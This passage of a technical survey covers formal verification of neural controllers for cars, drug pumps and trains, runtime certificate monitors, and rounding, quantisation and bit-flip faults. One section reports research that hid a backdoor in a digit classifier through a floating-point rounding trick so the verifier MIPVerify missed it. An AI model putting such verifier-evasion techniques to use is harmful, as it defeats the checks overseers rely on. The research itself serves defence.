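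This problem doesn't need a network, because the formula u = s′ − 2s meets the property exactly. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues call the example a "toy scenario" and note that a real car would also have to avoid obstacles and reach its destination. A network could use its share of the budget for such goals. If it does, the second theorem from 1990 no longer follows. In steady wind with a perfect sensor, the network in the table settles 1.2 from the centre line.

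### Assumptions in the equations

The theorem states its assumptions about the wind shift and the sensor error. The update equations contain others, which are easier to miss.

The model treats the car as a single point. If p is the middle of a car 1.8 metres wide, the theorem allows one side to hang almost 0.9 metres over the edge of the road. Keeping the whole car on the road would limit p to 2.1 and reduce the network's share from 1.25 to 0.35.

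The equations also put no limit on the car's sideways velocity. If a step lasts one second and the wind rises by 1 metre per second at every step, the theorem still applies after 100 seconds, and the car stays on the road by driving sideways into the wind at roughly 100 metres per second.

In the model, the wind carries the car at the wind's own speed, as it would a balloon. The original model defines wind speed as the distance the wind would blow a passive vehicle in one step. A weather station doesn't measure this distance, so its readings cannot directly confirm that the shift is at most 1.

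The car could partly check the two stated limits from its own data. After each step it can calculate (new reading) − 2s + s′ − u, which equals the wind shift plus a combination of sensor errors. If both assumptions are true, the result is at most 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2. A larger value means that at least one assumption is false, though not which one. In the second column of the table, the result would be between 2 and 3, but by then the car would already be off the road.

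This check would miss a constant error because the error cancels out. If the sensor always reads 1 too high, the check's result stays within its limit while the car may be as far as 3.25 from the centre. Detecting the error would require a second sensor or a landmark at a known position. Engineers can therefore try to monitor a stated limit, as a later section describes, but they may need extra equipment.

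### A racing car that steers by laser

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) verified neural controllers for a real vehicle, a small car built for the F1/10 racing competition. It drove through hallways with right-angle turns at up to about 2.4 metres per second. Its only sensor was lidar, which measures the distance to the first surface each of its laser rays hits. Ten times a second, a network converted these distances into a steering angle of up to 15 degrees left or right.

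Ivanov and colleagues trained the networks in simulation by reinforcement learning, giving them points for every step without a crash and deducting points for sharp steering, partly because smooth steering is easier to verify. Each network had two layers of 64 or 128 neurons. The neurons used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, because the verification tool, Verisig, could not handle ReLUs.

The car could start anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide in the middle of the hallway. Ivanov and colleagues set out to verify that it would never come within 0.3 metres of a wall for seven seconds, long enough to take one turn. They used Verisig, a reachability tool, which computes sets containing every state the car could reach. To keep those sets small, they cut the strip into pieces at most half a centimetre wide and verified each one separately.

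A full scan from the car's lidar has 1,081 rays. Verisig could verify some networks that used 21 rays. With 41 rays, it nearly finished verifying one network, but two of the 100 pieces were still running after 24 hours. It verified no networks that used 61 rays.

The networks took only about a tenth of the time. Most of the difficulty came from the model of the hallway and the lidar. When the car's position is uncertain, a ray near a corner might hit either of two walls, and the tool has to follow both possibilities. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

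Rays that run nearly parallel to a wall cause another problem. If the car is one metre from a wall and a ray meets the wall at 45 degrees, turning the car by one degree changes the measured distance by about 2.5 centimetres. At 15 degrees, the same turn can change it by 27 centimetres.

### Crashes after verification

Ivanov and colleagues then drove the real car with each of the twelve 21-ray networks, which were trained with either DDPG or TD3. The hallway had the same dimensions as the modeled one, but some of its surfaces were reflective. Each network made ten runs with most of these surfaces covered and ten with none covered. A run was safe if the car did not hit a wall.

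| Training method and layer size | Networks verified | Safe runs, reflective surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 | 2 of 3 | 28 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DDPG, 128 | 0 of 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| TD3, 64 | 3 of 3 | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| TD3, 128 | 2 of 3 | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

With the surfaces covered, about 91% of all runs were safe, so the simulation predicted the real car's safety well while the lidar worked. But verification made little difference to how safely a network drove. The seven verified networks were safe in 64 of 70 runs, and the other five in 45 of 50. Verisig had not found those five unsafe; it ran out of time on four and crashed on the fifth. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe driving under these conditions, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

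In the unmodified hallway, the two verified DDPG networks crashed in 18 of 20 runs. One of them crashed every time.

Missing lidar returns caused the crashes. When a shiny surface deflects a ray, the lidar gets no echo and reports that nothing is there, so the network receives the same input as if the wall had an opening. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the effect in simulation by removing five rays at random around the turn. The network that had crashed in all ten real runs was safe in 24% of simulated runs, while two TD3 networks were safe in 75% and 83%. They could not train a network that handled the fault reliably.

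The verification gave a hint of the trouble. Verisig needed smaller starting pieces for the two DDPG networks than for the TD3 networks, which Ivanov and colleagues interpret as a possible sign that a network is sensitive to small changes in its input. The five networks verified with the largest pieces were safe in 45 of 50 runs in the unmodified hallway. But all five were trained with TD3, so the training method might explain both the larger pieces and the safe runs.

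### A limit that nobody set

The crosswind theorem explicitly assumes that the sensor is off by no more than 0.25. The lidar proof also depends on an assumption about the sensor, but the property it proves mentions only walls and seconds. The assumption is in the formula for each ray, which uses the car's position and the angle to the wall to calculate the distance. That formula has no term for a ray that never returns, so the proof covers only scans in which every ray returns.

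Ivanov and colleagues could have limited the number of missing rays, for example to at most five of the 21 in any scan. But there are 27,896 ways to lose up to five rays, and the tool would have to allow for all of them in each of the about 70 scans the car takes in seven seconds. It already struggled with rays that might hit one of two walls. The networks they trained would probably have failed the stricter property anyway.

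Such a limit would also be difficult to monitor. The lidar reports its maximum range of five metres when a ray is lost and also, correctly, when a ray points down a long empty hallway, so a single reading cannot distinguish the two cases.

Makers of automated cars already list the conditions a system is designed for, such as places and times of day, in what the industry calls an operational design domain. They could add "no reflective walls" to the list, but only after someone has realised that reflective walls matter. Here it took driving a real car in a hallway to show how much they matter.

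Assumptions can also fail in simulation. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) studied a simulated highway car with a neural controller. They proved that a model of the car never collides with the cars ahead of or behind it in its lane, however long the trip. When they applied the model, they found that the written specification they had received was inconsistent with the simulator supplied with it. They tried to fix the inconsistencies and found numerous counterexamples, which suggested problems in the network's training environment.

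### From laser rays to camera images

Verification tools can now handle inputs much larger than 41 rays. Some can verify controllers that steer or brake from camera images with thousands of pixels, although *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) notes that few studies attempt this.

No formula gives the image a camera will produce at each position, so researchers train a second network to generate it. At each step, a reachability tool calculates the range of images this network could generate for the current set of states, and then the range of actions the controller could take in response.

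*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a braking car and three standard control problems. In one of those problems, where a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, the tool left 8.18% of the starting states undecided within a fixed computing time, compared with 21.88% when it split every dimension of an undecided region in half.

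In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) studied an emergency-braking problem. For each region of starting states, they tried either to prove the region safe or to find an unsafe run that starts in it. With grayscale images, they succeeded for every region, including the 38% that the best earlier tool had left unresolved. With colour images, a case nobody had verified before, they succeeded for over 80% of regions.

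Geng and colleagues' network generates exactly one image for each physical state, so it cannot represent the same scene in different light. They chose this design because earlier image generators used random inputs with no physical meaning, so tools had to account for images no camera would produce. Akinwande and colleagues instead give their network a few inputs for physical conditions such as lighting, each with a stated range. Their proofs cover every combination of values within those ranges, so they rest on a numerical assumption about lighting, like the one about the wind shift.

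The drawn images still have to match real ones. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee applies to a real system only as far as the image model is faithful, and they trained that model on simulated camera images. Geng and colleagues train theirs partly to make the controller choose the same action for a drawn image as for the original. But training reduces the average difference between the two actions, while the crosswind proof needs a limit on the sensor error at every step. A controller could brake correctly for every drawn image and nearly every real one, yet fail to brake when the real camera faces a low sun.

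## Certificates checked while the vehicle is driving

A proof made before a car goes on sale has to cover every input its network might receive. The alternative is to certify each action just before the car takes it. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) proposes a design in which the main controller, which may contain any neural network, sends a small monitor a proposed action and evidence that the action is safe. If the evidence fails the monitor's check, the car brakes. The controller and monitor correspond to the producer and consumer in the 1996 scheme, but each certificate covers only one action at one moment.

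### Evidence that the road is clear

A certificate contains the proposed action, some sensor readings and, where needed, an interpretation of them, such as the position of the lane lines. The sensor signs its readings, so the controller can choose which ones to submit but can't invent any.

Jackson and colleagues' main example is a car driving through snow. Lidar rays bounce off snowflakes, so a monitor reading the raw scan would have to distinguish snow from obstacles. Instead, the controller does this difficult filtering and sends the monitor only the points it classifies as not snow. Each point is physical evidence that nothing blocked the straight line between it and the sensor. If enough points cover the lane ahead, any obstacle must be small enough to fit between them.

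The monitor checks four conditions, measuring the spacing on an upright plane at the stopping distance:

- **Distance:** every point is at least the stopping distance away.
- **Spread:** the points reach both edges of the lane, and the rows of points cover the required height.
- **Horizontal spacing:** neighbouring points in a row are no more than a set distance apart.
- **Vertical spacing:** neighbouring rows are no more than a set distance apart, and each point is close to its row's stated height.

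If the controller mistakes a fallen branch for snow and removes the branch's points, the gap they leave fails the spacing check. Any of the branch's points that it keeps fail the distance check.

The monitor is 32 lines of Python, while the controller and its libraries are 2,162 lines even without any machine learning. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code matches its conditions. They also proved a lemma about gaps between points on a line and used the solver Z3 to check it for up to about 100 points.

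Jackson and colleagues make a small mistake when they apply the lemma to the road. They claim to rule out any obstacle that is wider than the horizontal spacing and taller than the row spacing plus the permitted deviation, but the height limit should include the deviation twice. Suppose rows may be 10 centimetres apart and points may deviate by 2, so the claimed limit is 12. If the upper row's points are 2 centimetres too high and the lower row's are 2 too low, the gap is 14 centimetres, and an obstacle 13 centimetres tall fits inside it.

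The check's reliability also depends on who sets the limits. Jackson and colleagues list the stopping distance and the permitted spacings among the certificate's contents. If a faulty controller could choose these values, it might set the stopping distance to zero and pass. *“Certified Control” Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (Richmond, 2020) describes an earlier version that builds the stopping distance and the lane size into the monitor. Even a built-in distance can be too short in snow, and lidar points provide no evidence about the road's grip.

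### Missed hazards and false alarms

Richmond's controller reduces each scan from more than 25,000 points to about 70. This cuts the monitor's checking time from 3.3 to 0.6 milliseconds, and a new scan arrives every 50 milliseconds. Signing and verifying 100 points takes another 1.4 milliseconds if the sensor and monitor share a secret key, though the test car did not yet use signatures.

The researchers tested the design on a one-tenth-scale car. When they dropped paper confetti in front of it to simulate snow, the monitor accepted the certificate. They then made the controller filter out too much, including thin plastic cables that represented branches, and the monitor rejected the certificate. They report no error rates for these tests.

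The farther away an obstacle is, the wider it must be for the monitor to rule it out. Richmond calculates that, with one choice of spacing, the monitor rules out obstacles at least 3.5 centimetres wide at 3.7 metres, but only those at least 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour. At that range, an accepted certificate rules out a car but not a motorcycle. A parking barrier could also lie between the lidar's 16 rows, and a tall, thin pole could stand between neighbouring points.

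A paper bag can cause a false alarm because it leaves the same gap as a rock. Missing lidar returns also leave gaps, so the shiny walls that made the lidar racing car crash would probably make this car stop. The car could also stop on an open road, because a ray that meets nothing within range returns no point. A mirror that deflects a ray onto something farther away is more dangerous, because the sensor then signs a point with the wrong distance. Richmond's signatures do not protect against such physical tricks.

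Jackson and colleagues also designed a certificate for lane lines and tested it on recorded drives with openpilot, a driving system that finds lanes with a neural network. Their monitor checks that the proposed lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the signed image. It caught several mistakes, but it also raised false alarms when queuing cars hid the lines or the paint had faded. Each check took about 0.18 seconds, which they consider too slow for a production car.

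### When rejection makes a train less safe

Roßbach and Leuschel (2023), in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, measured error rates for a similar checker. A network finds railway signs in an image, and the checker uses classical image processing to test whether the shapes inside each sign have the expected sizes and angles. On 28,283 generated images, the checker reduced the smallest network's false detections from 4,597 to 2. It also rejected 3,800 of the 25,514 correct detections, about 15%. Roßbach and Leuschel have not yet verified the checker's code.

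In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024), Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues added such a checker to a simulated train. The train already had a safety shield, which stopped the train if it detected no signal where a map showed one. The share of safe runs fell from 82.8% without the checker to 63.0% with it (500 runs each), even though the checker rejected every false detection.

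The checker also rejected genuine stop signals. If a signal first gave permission to pass and then changed back to stop, the shield no longer applied, and the train ignored a rejected detection and ran past the signal. Jackson and colleagues' car, by contrast, brakes after a rejection. When Gruteser and colleagues exempted stop signals from the check, 80.4% of runs were safe.

### Backup controllers

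The older Simplex architecture, which needs no certificates, pairs a high-performance controller with a simple, verified backup, and a monitor switches between them. The designer identifies a recovery region, the states from which the backup can always keep the system safe, and the monitor switches at its boundary. Jackson and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 777, whose backup controller uses the control laws of the older 747. The backup doesn't have to match the main controller's abilities, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. However, engineers must design the switching rule separately for each system, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

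Jackson and colleagues object that Simplex assumes reliable perception. If the monitor and the backup get their data from the same neural network as the main controller, none of the three will detect a pedestrian the network misses. They considered giving the monitor its own simple perception, but concluded that it would either brake for snow or overlook a motorcycle. Perception good enough to avoid both errors would be too complex to verify.

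*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes Perception Simplex, in which a monitor reads the lidar directly, using a classical algorithm with a proven detection limit. The monitor always detects an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Engineers can use this limit to calculate a safe maximum speed. The monitor's only response is a full stop, which can make the car overcautious.

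In Bansal and colleagues' design, the monitor first reports which constraints the main system's action violates and requests another action. It uses the emergency action only if the new proposal also violates a constraint. Their safety proof assumes that a safe action always exists and leads to a state where another safe action exists.

### Monitors derived from a proved model

Engineers can also derive the monitor from a proof. In the cruise-control example, the proof covers every controller that stays within an envelope of permitted actions. The ModelPlex method turns such a proved model into two run-time tests, according to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019). A controller monitor tests whether each action is within the envelope, and a plant monitor tests whether the measured motion agrees with the model.

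The plant monitor can detect a false environment assumption, but sometimes too late. Suppose the car is 30 metres behind another, closing at 10 metres per second and accelerating at 2 metres per second squared. The model predicts a gap of 19 metres after one second. If the car ahead brakes at 8 metres per second squared during that second, the gap is only 15 metres and the closing speed is 20 metres per second. The plant monitor would flag the difference, but by then the car needs 40 metres to stop closing the gap, even if the car ahead brakes no further.

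*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) converts these monitors into machine code through a chain of proofs in three theorem provers. The resulting program wraps an unverified controller, corrects its unsafe actions and flags departures from the model. Bohrer and colleagues tested it on ordinary robot hardware. They say the remaining safety question is whether the model accurately represents the physical environment.

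### Checking a barrier function just ahead

Another way to describe safe behaviour is with a barrier function, which assigns a number B(x) to every state x and meets three conditions:

1. B(x) ≥ 0 in every starting state.
2. B(x) < 0 in every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B(x) ≥ 0, dB/dt + α(B(x)) ≥ 0.

Here dB/dt is the rate at which B changes as the system moves, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The third condition limits how fast B can fall. This limit shrinks as B approaches zero, and B can't fall any further once it reaches zero, so a system that starts with B ≥ 0 never becomes unsafe.

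For the car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared, let B be the gap minus the braking distance v²/10, and let α(B) = B. At a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, B is 20. Accelerating at 2 metres per second squared makes B fall by 14 per second, which is allowed because −14 + 20 is positive. At a gap of 19 metres and a closing speed of 12 metres per second, B is 4.6. The same acceleration would make B fall by 16.8 per second, and −16.8 + 4.6 is negative, so the third condition requires the car to brake at about 3.1 metres per second squared or more.

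For complicated systems, researchers train a neural network to serve as B. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to train the network on sample states and then use a solver to check that the conditions hold everywhere. Such networks are often called neural certificates, but they prove nothing until someone has checked the conditions.

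Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check the conditions during operation, and only for states the system could soon reach:

1. The monitor calculates a region containing every state the system could reach within a chosen time, given the limits on its controls.
2. If this region contains no unsafe state, the system continues.
3. Otherwise, the monitor searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a place where B = 0. Around that place, the ReLU network reduces to a single linear formula, so the conditions are easy to check.
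4. The monitor then checks neighbouring pieces of the boundary, where one more ReLU has switched on or off, as far as the reachable region extends. If any piece fails, it triggers a fail-safe.

The experiments tested four barrier networks on a simulated satellite docking, with 323 random starting states. For comparison, the tool SEEV was used to try to verify each network in advance.

| Layers × neurons per layer | SEEV's result | Runs with a violation, 4 seconds ahead | Runs with a violation, 20 seconds ahead |
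|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 8 | Safe, 50 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 4 × 8 | Safe, 253 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 8 × 16 | None after 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 × 16 | Unsafe, 6 seconds | 5 | 181 |

For the 8 × 16 network, the published counts at 20 seconds cover only 306 of the 323 runs. A violation means the conditions fail somewhere the satellite could reach, though it might never have gone there.

The checks averaged less than 16 milliseconds per step, well under the 100 milliseconds between control decisions. But the guarantee requires every check to finish in time, which an average does not establish. Henzinger and colleagues warn that checking can take longer near the boundary, where a fail-safe may also have too little time to work.

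### Changing the network without a new proof

All these monitors let a manufacturer retrain or replace the controller without proving anything about the new one. A monitor could do the same for the vancomycin device. Proving that every dose keeps the concentration under the limit takes a solver, but a monitor can check a single dose with one multiplication and one addition. With the constants in Daggitt and colleagues' appendix, it could cap each dose at (30 − current concentration)/0.0415.

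Their induction covers any dosing rule with the property, so it would cover a network of any size behind this cap. If a patient's kidneys deteriorated, staff could change the 0.0415 without waiting for a new certificate. The crosswind car could use the formula u = s′ − 2s as its backup whenever its network broke the required limit. A proof made in advance would still be useful because it would show that the monitor never needs to intervene.

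But the cap depends on the same model as the original proof, so it allows the same overdose in a patient who clears the drug slowly. It also sets no minimum dose.

### Whether stopping is safe

Every monitor needs a safe fallback for when a check fails. A car can often brake, but Jackson and colleagues call emergency braking on a clear highway unacceptable. They also acknowledge that their design is harder to justify where interventions are themselves risky.

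Withholding vancomycin keeps its concentration under the upper limit once earlier doses have peaked, but it leaves the infection untreated. Stopping insulin may not even prevent the immediate danger of low glucose. Suppose one unit lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the patient is at 120 with two units still to take effect. Unless the patient ate, glucose would fall to about 20 even if the pump stopped. The pump has no safe action left, so Bansal and colleagues' assumption fails. To prevent this, a monitor would need to reject an earlier dose, which requires a model of how insulin already in the body will act.

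Leaving the pump off is also dangerous, because glucose rises without insulin. A backup could give the patient's usual background dose when glucose is high and stop the insulin when it is low. But if the sensor reads falsely low, the backup would stop insulin for a patient who needs more.

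## From the network that was proved to the code that runs

A certificate that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold on the device, because the device rounds numbers, often stores compressed weights, and runs machine code that several tools have produced from the trained network.

### Sums that depend on their order

Most processors store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep about 7 significant digits in the 32-bit format and about 16 in the 64-bit format. Because the processor rounds as it goes, the order of additions can affect the total. Suppose a pump has delivered 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 units of insulin, and a rule forbids any total above 0.6. In 64-bit arithmetic:

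- (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, which breaks the rule
- 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6, which does not

Every neuron computes a sum like this, usually with many more terms. ONNX, a standard file format for networks, does not fix the order of operations, as Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. The same file can therefore produce different outputs on different machines.

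The rounding error is usually tiny, but it can be as large as the correct answer when big numbers cancel. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 1 if the processor subtracts first, but 0 if it works from left to right, because the format has no number between 100,000,000 and 100,000,008.

Rounding can also break a property that is true of the exact function. The softsign function, x/(|x| + 1), increases with x for positive x. Manino and colleagues show that in 32-bit arithmetic, raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to 0.93749994. The rule that more insulin must never raise predicted glucose is the same kind of property, so a device might break it by a tiny amount even if the proof for exact arithmetic is valid.

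### Verified networks that failed when run

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify, a solver that in theory always finds either a proof or a counterexample. They adjusted the brightness of 32 handwritten digits and 32 small colour photographs until MIPVerify's robustness claim for each was only just true. Then they ran the networks with five routines from PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. In 82 of the 320 combinations of image and routine, they found an image that the network misclassified despite MIPVerify's robustness claim. The fastest and least precise routine accounted for 32 of the 82.

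Jia and Rinard also tested CROWN, a forerunner of the competition winner α,β-CROWN. CROWN calculates bounds and can fail to reach an answer. It certified none of the adjusted digits, so it produced no false certificates for them. But it did certify a network they had built to produce a false certificate, and they found violations in that network with all five routines.

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a small network whose answer depends on a rounding error. The verifier MIPVerify, which relies on a separate program for its calculations, missed the violation in all 8,500 versions of the network, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK. The researchers then used this network to hide a backdoor in a digit classifier, so that a small change to any image would make the classifier give a different answer. MIPVerify reported that 4.38%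 of test images were vulnerable, the same figure as without the backdoor, when the true figure was 100%.

Zombori and colleagues found that tiny random changes to the weights defeat this attack. About half the time, the changes disabled the backdoor. When they didn't, MIPVerify detected it for 76% to 98% of test images, depending on the size of the changes. The researchers expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

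Both studies looked for failures, and ordinary networks seem to fail much less often. When Manino and colleagues translated networks from the VNN-COMP competition into C, they reproduced the known violations of all but 2 of 208 properties. They had no way to check whether the properties that solvers had proved were still true of the C code, which is the more important question. Proof-carrying code is also meant for cases where the consumer does not trust the producer, so the consumer can't assume that a network is ordinary.

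A checker that uses exact arithmetic would have rejected any proof that Zombori and colleagues' network has the property, because the property is false in exact arithmetic too. Such a checker can't detect the failure when a property is true in exact arithmetic and fails only on the device.

A checker could calculate the effect of rounding in a small controller. In 32-bit arithmetic, the error in a sum of n products is at most about n × 6 × 10<sup>−8</sup> times the total of their absolute values, regardless of the order in which they are added. The last neuron of the vancomycin network adds 64 products and a constant. If their absolute values total 2,000, rounding in this neuron changes the dose by less than 0.01 units, which changes the peak concentration by less than 0.0004. The earlier layers add errors of their own, but proving a limit of 29.9 instead of 30 would probably leave more than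 enough margin. The checker would reject a network with very large weights that cancel each other, because its error bound would be too large.

Jia and Rinard warn against choosing a margin without such a calculation. The calculation applies to only one way of computing the sum, since some fast routines rearrange the multiplications as well. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend that verifiers state which implementations their results cover.

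### Eight-bit networks

Small devices often use quantised networks, which store each weight as an 8-bit integer. This takes a quarter of the memory of the 32-bit format and lets the device use integer arithmetic. In a common scheme, each weight equals a step size times an integer from −127 to 127. The step size is the layer's largest absolute weight divided by 127. Many devices also round each neuron's output to an integer and cap it.

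The quantised network is a different function from the original. The crosswind car's formula, u = s′ − 2s, has weights of 1 and −2, so the step size is 2/127. The weight of −2 is exactly −127 steps, but the weight of 1 is 63.5 steps, which rounds to 64 and changes the weight to 1.0079. For a reading of 3.25, this makes the output wrong by about 0.026. The formula still satisfies the car's network property, which allows a deviation of up to 1.25, but a trained network that already deviates by 1.24 might not satisfy it after quantisation.

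Rounding the output can be a bigger problem. If the vancomycin device stores doses from 0 to 723 as 8-bit numbers, the doses it can represent are about 2.8 units apart. Rounding can then add up to 1.4 units to a dose, and a network proved to stay under 30 could reach 30.06.

A manufacturer can extend the original proof by bounding the difference between the two networks' outputs. If the original output is always at most L − δ, and the quantised output never differs from it by more than δ, the quantised output is at most L. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) bounds this difference for ten of the ACAS Xu networks, quantised to 6, 8 and 10 bits. It compares a fast method, a slower version with extra constraints, and the symbolic method of an existing tool, QEBVerif. Each test covered a box of inputs around the same point. The table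 gives the average width of the interval that must contain the difference, and the average time in milliseconds.

| Width of box (share of each input's range) | Fast method | With constraints | QEBVerif |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.3 (1 ms) | 1.4 (94 ms) | 8.5 (422 ms) |
| 10% | 175 (3 ms) | 112 (413 ms) | 74 (611 ms) |
| 20% | 1,108 (3 ms) | 706 (691 ms) | 435 (660 ms) |

The intervals become far too wide as the boxes grow. For fairly large boxes, the number of bits hardly affected the results of Debbas and colleagues' two methods, so most of the width comes from the methods' approximations rather than from quantisation. Small boxes give tighter intervals, but covering the full range of all five inputs would take about 147 million of the smallest ones. At 94 milliseconds each, that is about five months of computing for one network.

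The alternative is to verify the quantised network directly. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume full-precision arithmetic. Jia and Rinard suggest quantisation as a remedy for rounding errors, because adding integers in a different order never changes the total. This holds only if the total fits in the space the device reserves for it. A neuron with 128 inputs can reach a total of about 4.1 million, which would overflow a 16-bit number. According to Debbas and colleagues, however, exact methods for quantised networks require a lot of computation and scale poorly to larger networks.

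The certificates based on Farkas' lemma could cover rounding as well. If y is x rounded to the nearest integer, then it satisfies the linear inequalities y ≤ x + ½ and y ≥ x − ½, which a solver can add to its list and a checker can handle like any others. Some true properties could not be proved this way, because the inequalities also allow values of y that are not integers.

Some controllers have so few possible inputs that every one can be tested, without a solver. Five 8-bit inputs have 256<sup>5</sup> possible combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. Running the vancomycin network on all of them would take about 10<sup>16</sup> multiplications, or roughly three hours on hardware that performs a trillion per second. A regulator could do this and know whether the property holds for every input the network can receive. The specification would still have to allow for rounding in the measurements.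 Exhaustive testing produces no short certificate, so anyone who doubts the result has to repeat the run. It is also infeasible for an insulin controller whose input is three hours of glucose readings and doses.

### From the model file to machine code

Tools such as onnx2c convert a model file into a C program, which fixes the order of operations that the file leaves open. Manino and colleagues tested whether software verifiers, which analyse program code and take rounding into account, can prove properties of such programs. They gave eight verifiers 912 problems, with 15 minutes of processor time for each. On average, the verifiers answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no answer for the rest.

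CBMC solved the most problems, 371, but raised 121 false alarms. PeSCo declared ten faulty programs safe, which is a more dangerous mistake. ESBMC solved 162 without an error, although its 2026 version solved only 114. The problems most like the cases in the earlier sections were 296 properties of small control networks, each with two layers of 64 to 256 neurons. CBMC solved 80 of them, and the other seven tools solved none.

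These tools are not ready to certify a controller, so the practical option is to prove properties of the network and then show that each later step preserves them. Researchers are working on several of those steps. *TensorRight* (2025) automatically verifies the rewrites that compilers use to speed up a network's operations, and *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (2026) deals with the step from compiler to specialised chip.

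A small controller may not need such general tools. Its code is a few loops that multiply, add and round numbers from a table. An engineer could write those loops once in C, prove them correct in a proof assistant, and then change only the table.

The step from C to machine code has the best tool, CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its transformations preserve the meaning of the program. It therefore can't reorder floating-point additions in a way that changes the result, which some compilers do when programmers ask for maximum speed. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes CompCert's use in a safety system for nuclear plants, where it compiles automatically generated C code for Arm processors. Rocq rechecks the proof each time engineers build CompCert from source. In studies using randomly generated programs, CompCert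 had orders of magnitude fewer bugs than ordinary compilers.

CompCert's proof doesn't cover some extensions to the compiler, and the nuclear platform's developers strictly avoid those. The proof also doesn't cover the separate linker, which combines the compiled pieces into one program afterwards. The processor has to behave as the proof assumes.

Since CompCert's proof is in Rocq, a developer could in principle combine it with Daggitt and colleagues' proof about vancomycin. If someone also proved the C code and replaced the axiom about the network, the result would be a single theorem running from the patient model to the machine code. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents took six weeks to port a verified C compiler to Lean, the proof assistant TorchLean uses. VeriPhy already reaches machine code, but for a monitor around the controller rather than for a network.

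Komendantskaya's scheme includes a proof about input conversion, but that proof has to use the same constants as the device. Manino and colleagues attribute the loss of a $370 million rocket to type conversion errors.

### Faults in memory

Even correct code can run with the wrong weights if a memory fault changes a stored bit. Such faults can happen by accident, or attackers can cause them. Flipping one bit can turn a weight of 85 into −43 in an 8-bit network, or 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup> in a 32-bit floating-point network.

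*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, a tool that tries to prove that a network keeps a property despite such changes. By default it considers changes to any single weight or constant. For the vancomycin network with 8-bit weights, that would mean about 73,000 possible one-bit faults. BFAVerifier treats the affected weight as an unknown within a range, which made it up to 30 times faster than checking the faults one by one.

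Zhang and colleagues tested it on ACAS Xu and digit-recognition networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons and weights of 4 to 8 bits. It proved most of the networks safe from these attacks for the inputs they chose. They assume the device converts the weights back to fractions and calculates in floating-point arithmetic, so rounding remains a problem.

### What a loader would have to check

Necula and Lee's consumer checked the machine code itself, whereas the solver's result in the vancomycin and crosswind examples concerns a model file, which the device may never store. Vehicle's hash of that file can't reveal a mistake in converting it. To close this gap, a loader would have to check three things in addition to the certificate:

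- a hash of the weights, calculated from the numbers actually in the device's memory
- the arithmetic, including the number format, the rounding rule, the space for totals and, for floating-point numbers, the order of additions
- the scaling constants that convert measurements into inputs and the output into a dose

A hash of the weights alone would miss serious errors. Suppose the weights and the proof are both correct, but the certificate assumes that the device divides the drug concentration by 30 before passing it to the network, when the device actually divides by 50. At a concentration of 25, the network receives 0.5, which it was trained to treat as a concentration of 15. The certificate then allows a dose of 361 units, which would raise the patient's concentration to 40.

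The loader could check the arithmetic by comparing a hash of the compiled routine with one in the certificate. It would also need to recheck the weights while the device runs, because a bit can flip after loading.

The loader could come closer to the 1996 scheme by deriving the statement to be proved. If the device has a fixed routine that engineers have proved correct, an update consists only of new weights and scaling constants. The loader could turn these into linear constraints, add the inequalities for rounding, and check the multipliers in exact integer arithmetic. A certificate with thousands of leaves might be too large for a pump. In that case, a hospital computer could check it and send the pump a signed hash of the approved weights, routine and constants, but the pump would then rely on that computer's check.

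## What device regulators ask for and where a proof would count

A device must meet the rules for sale before its loader can accept updates in a hospital or a car. Regulators mostly judge software by the process its makers followed and the tests it passed. The rules for medical devices, cars and aircraft allow a proof about a neural network as evidence but do not require one. Aviation software standards go furthest, already letting formal proof replace some tests.

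### The safety case

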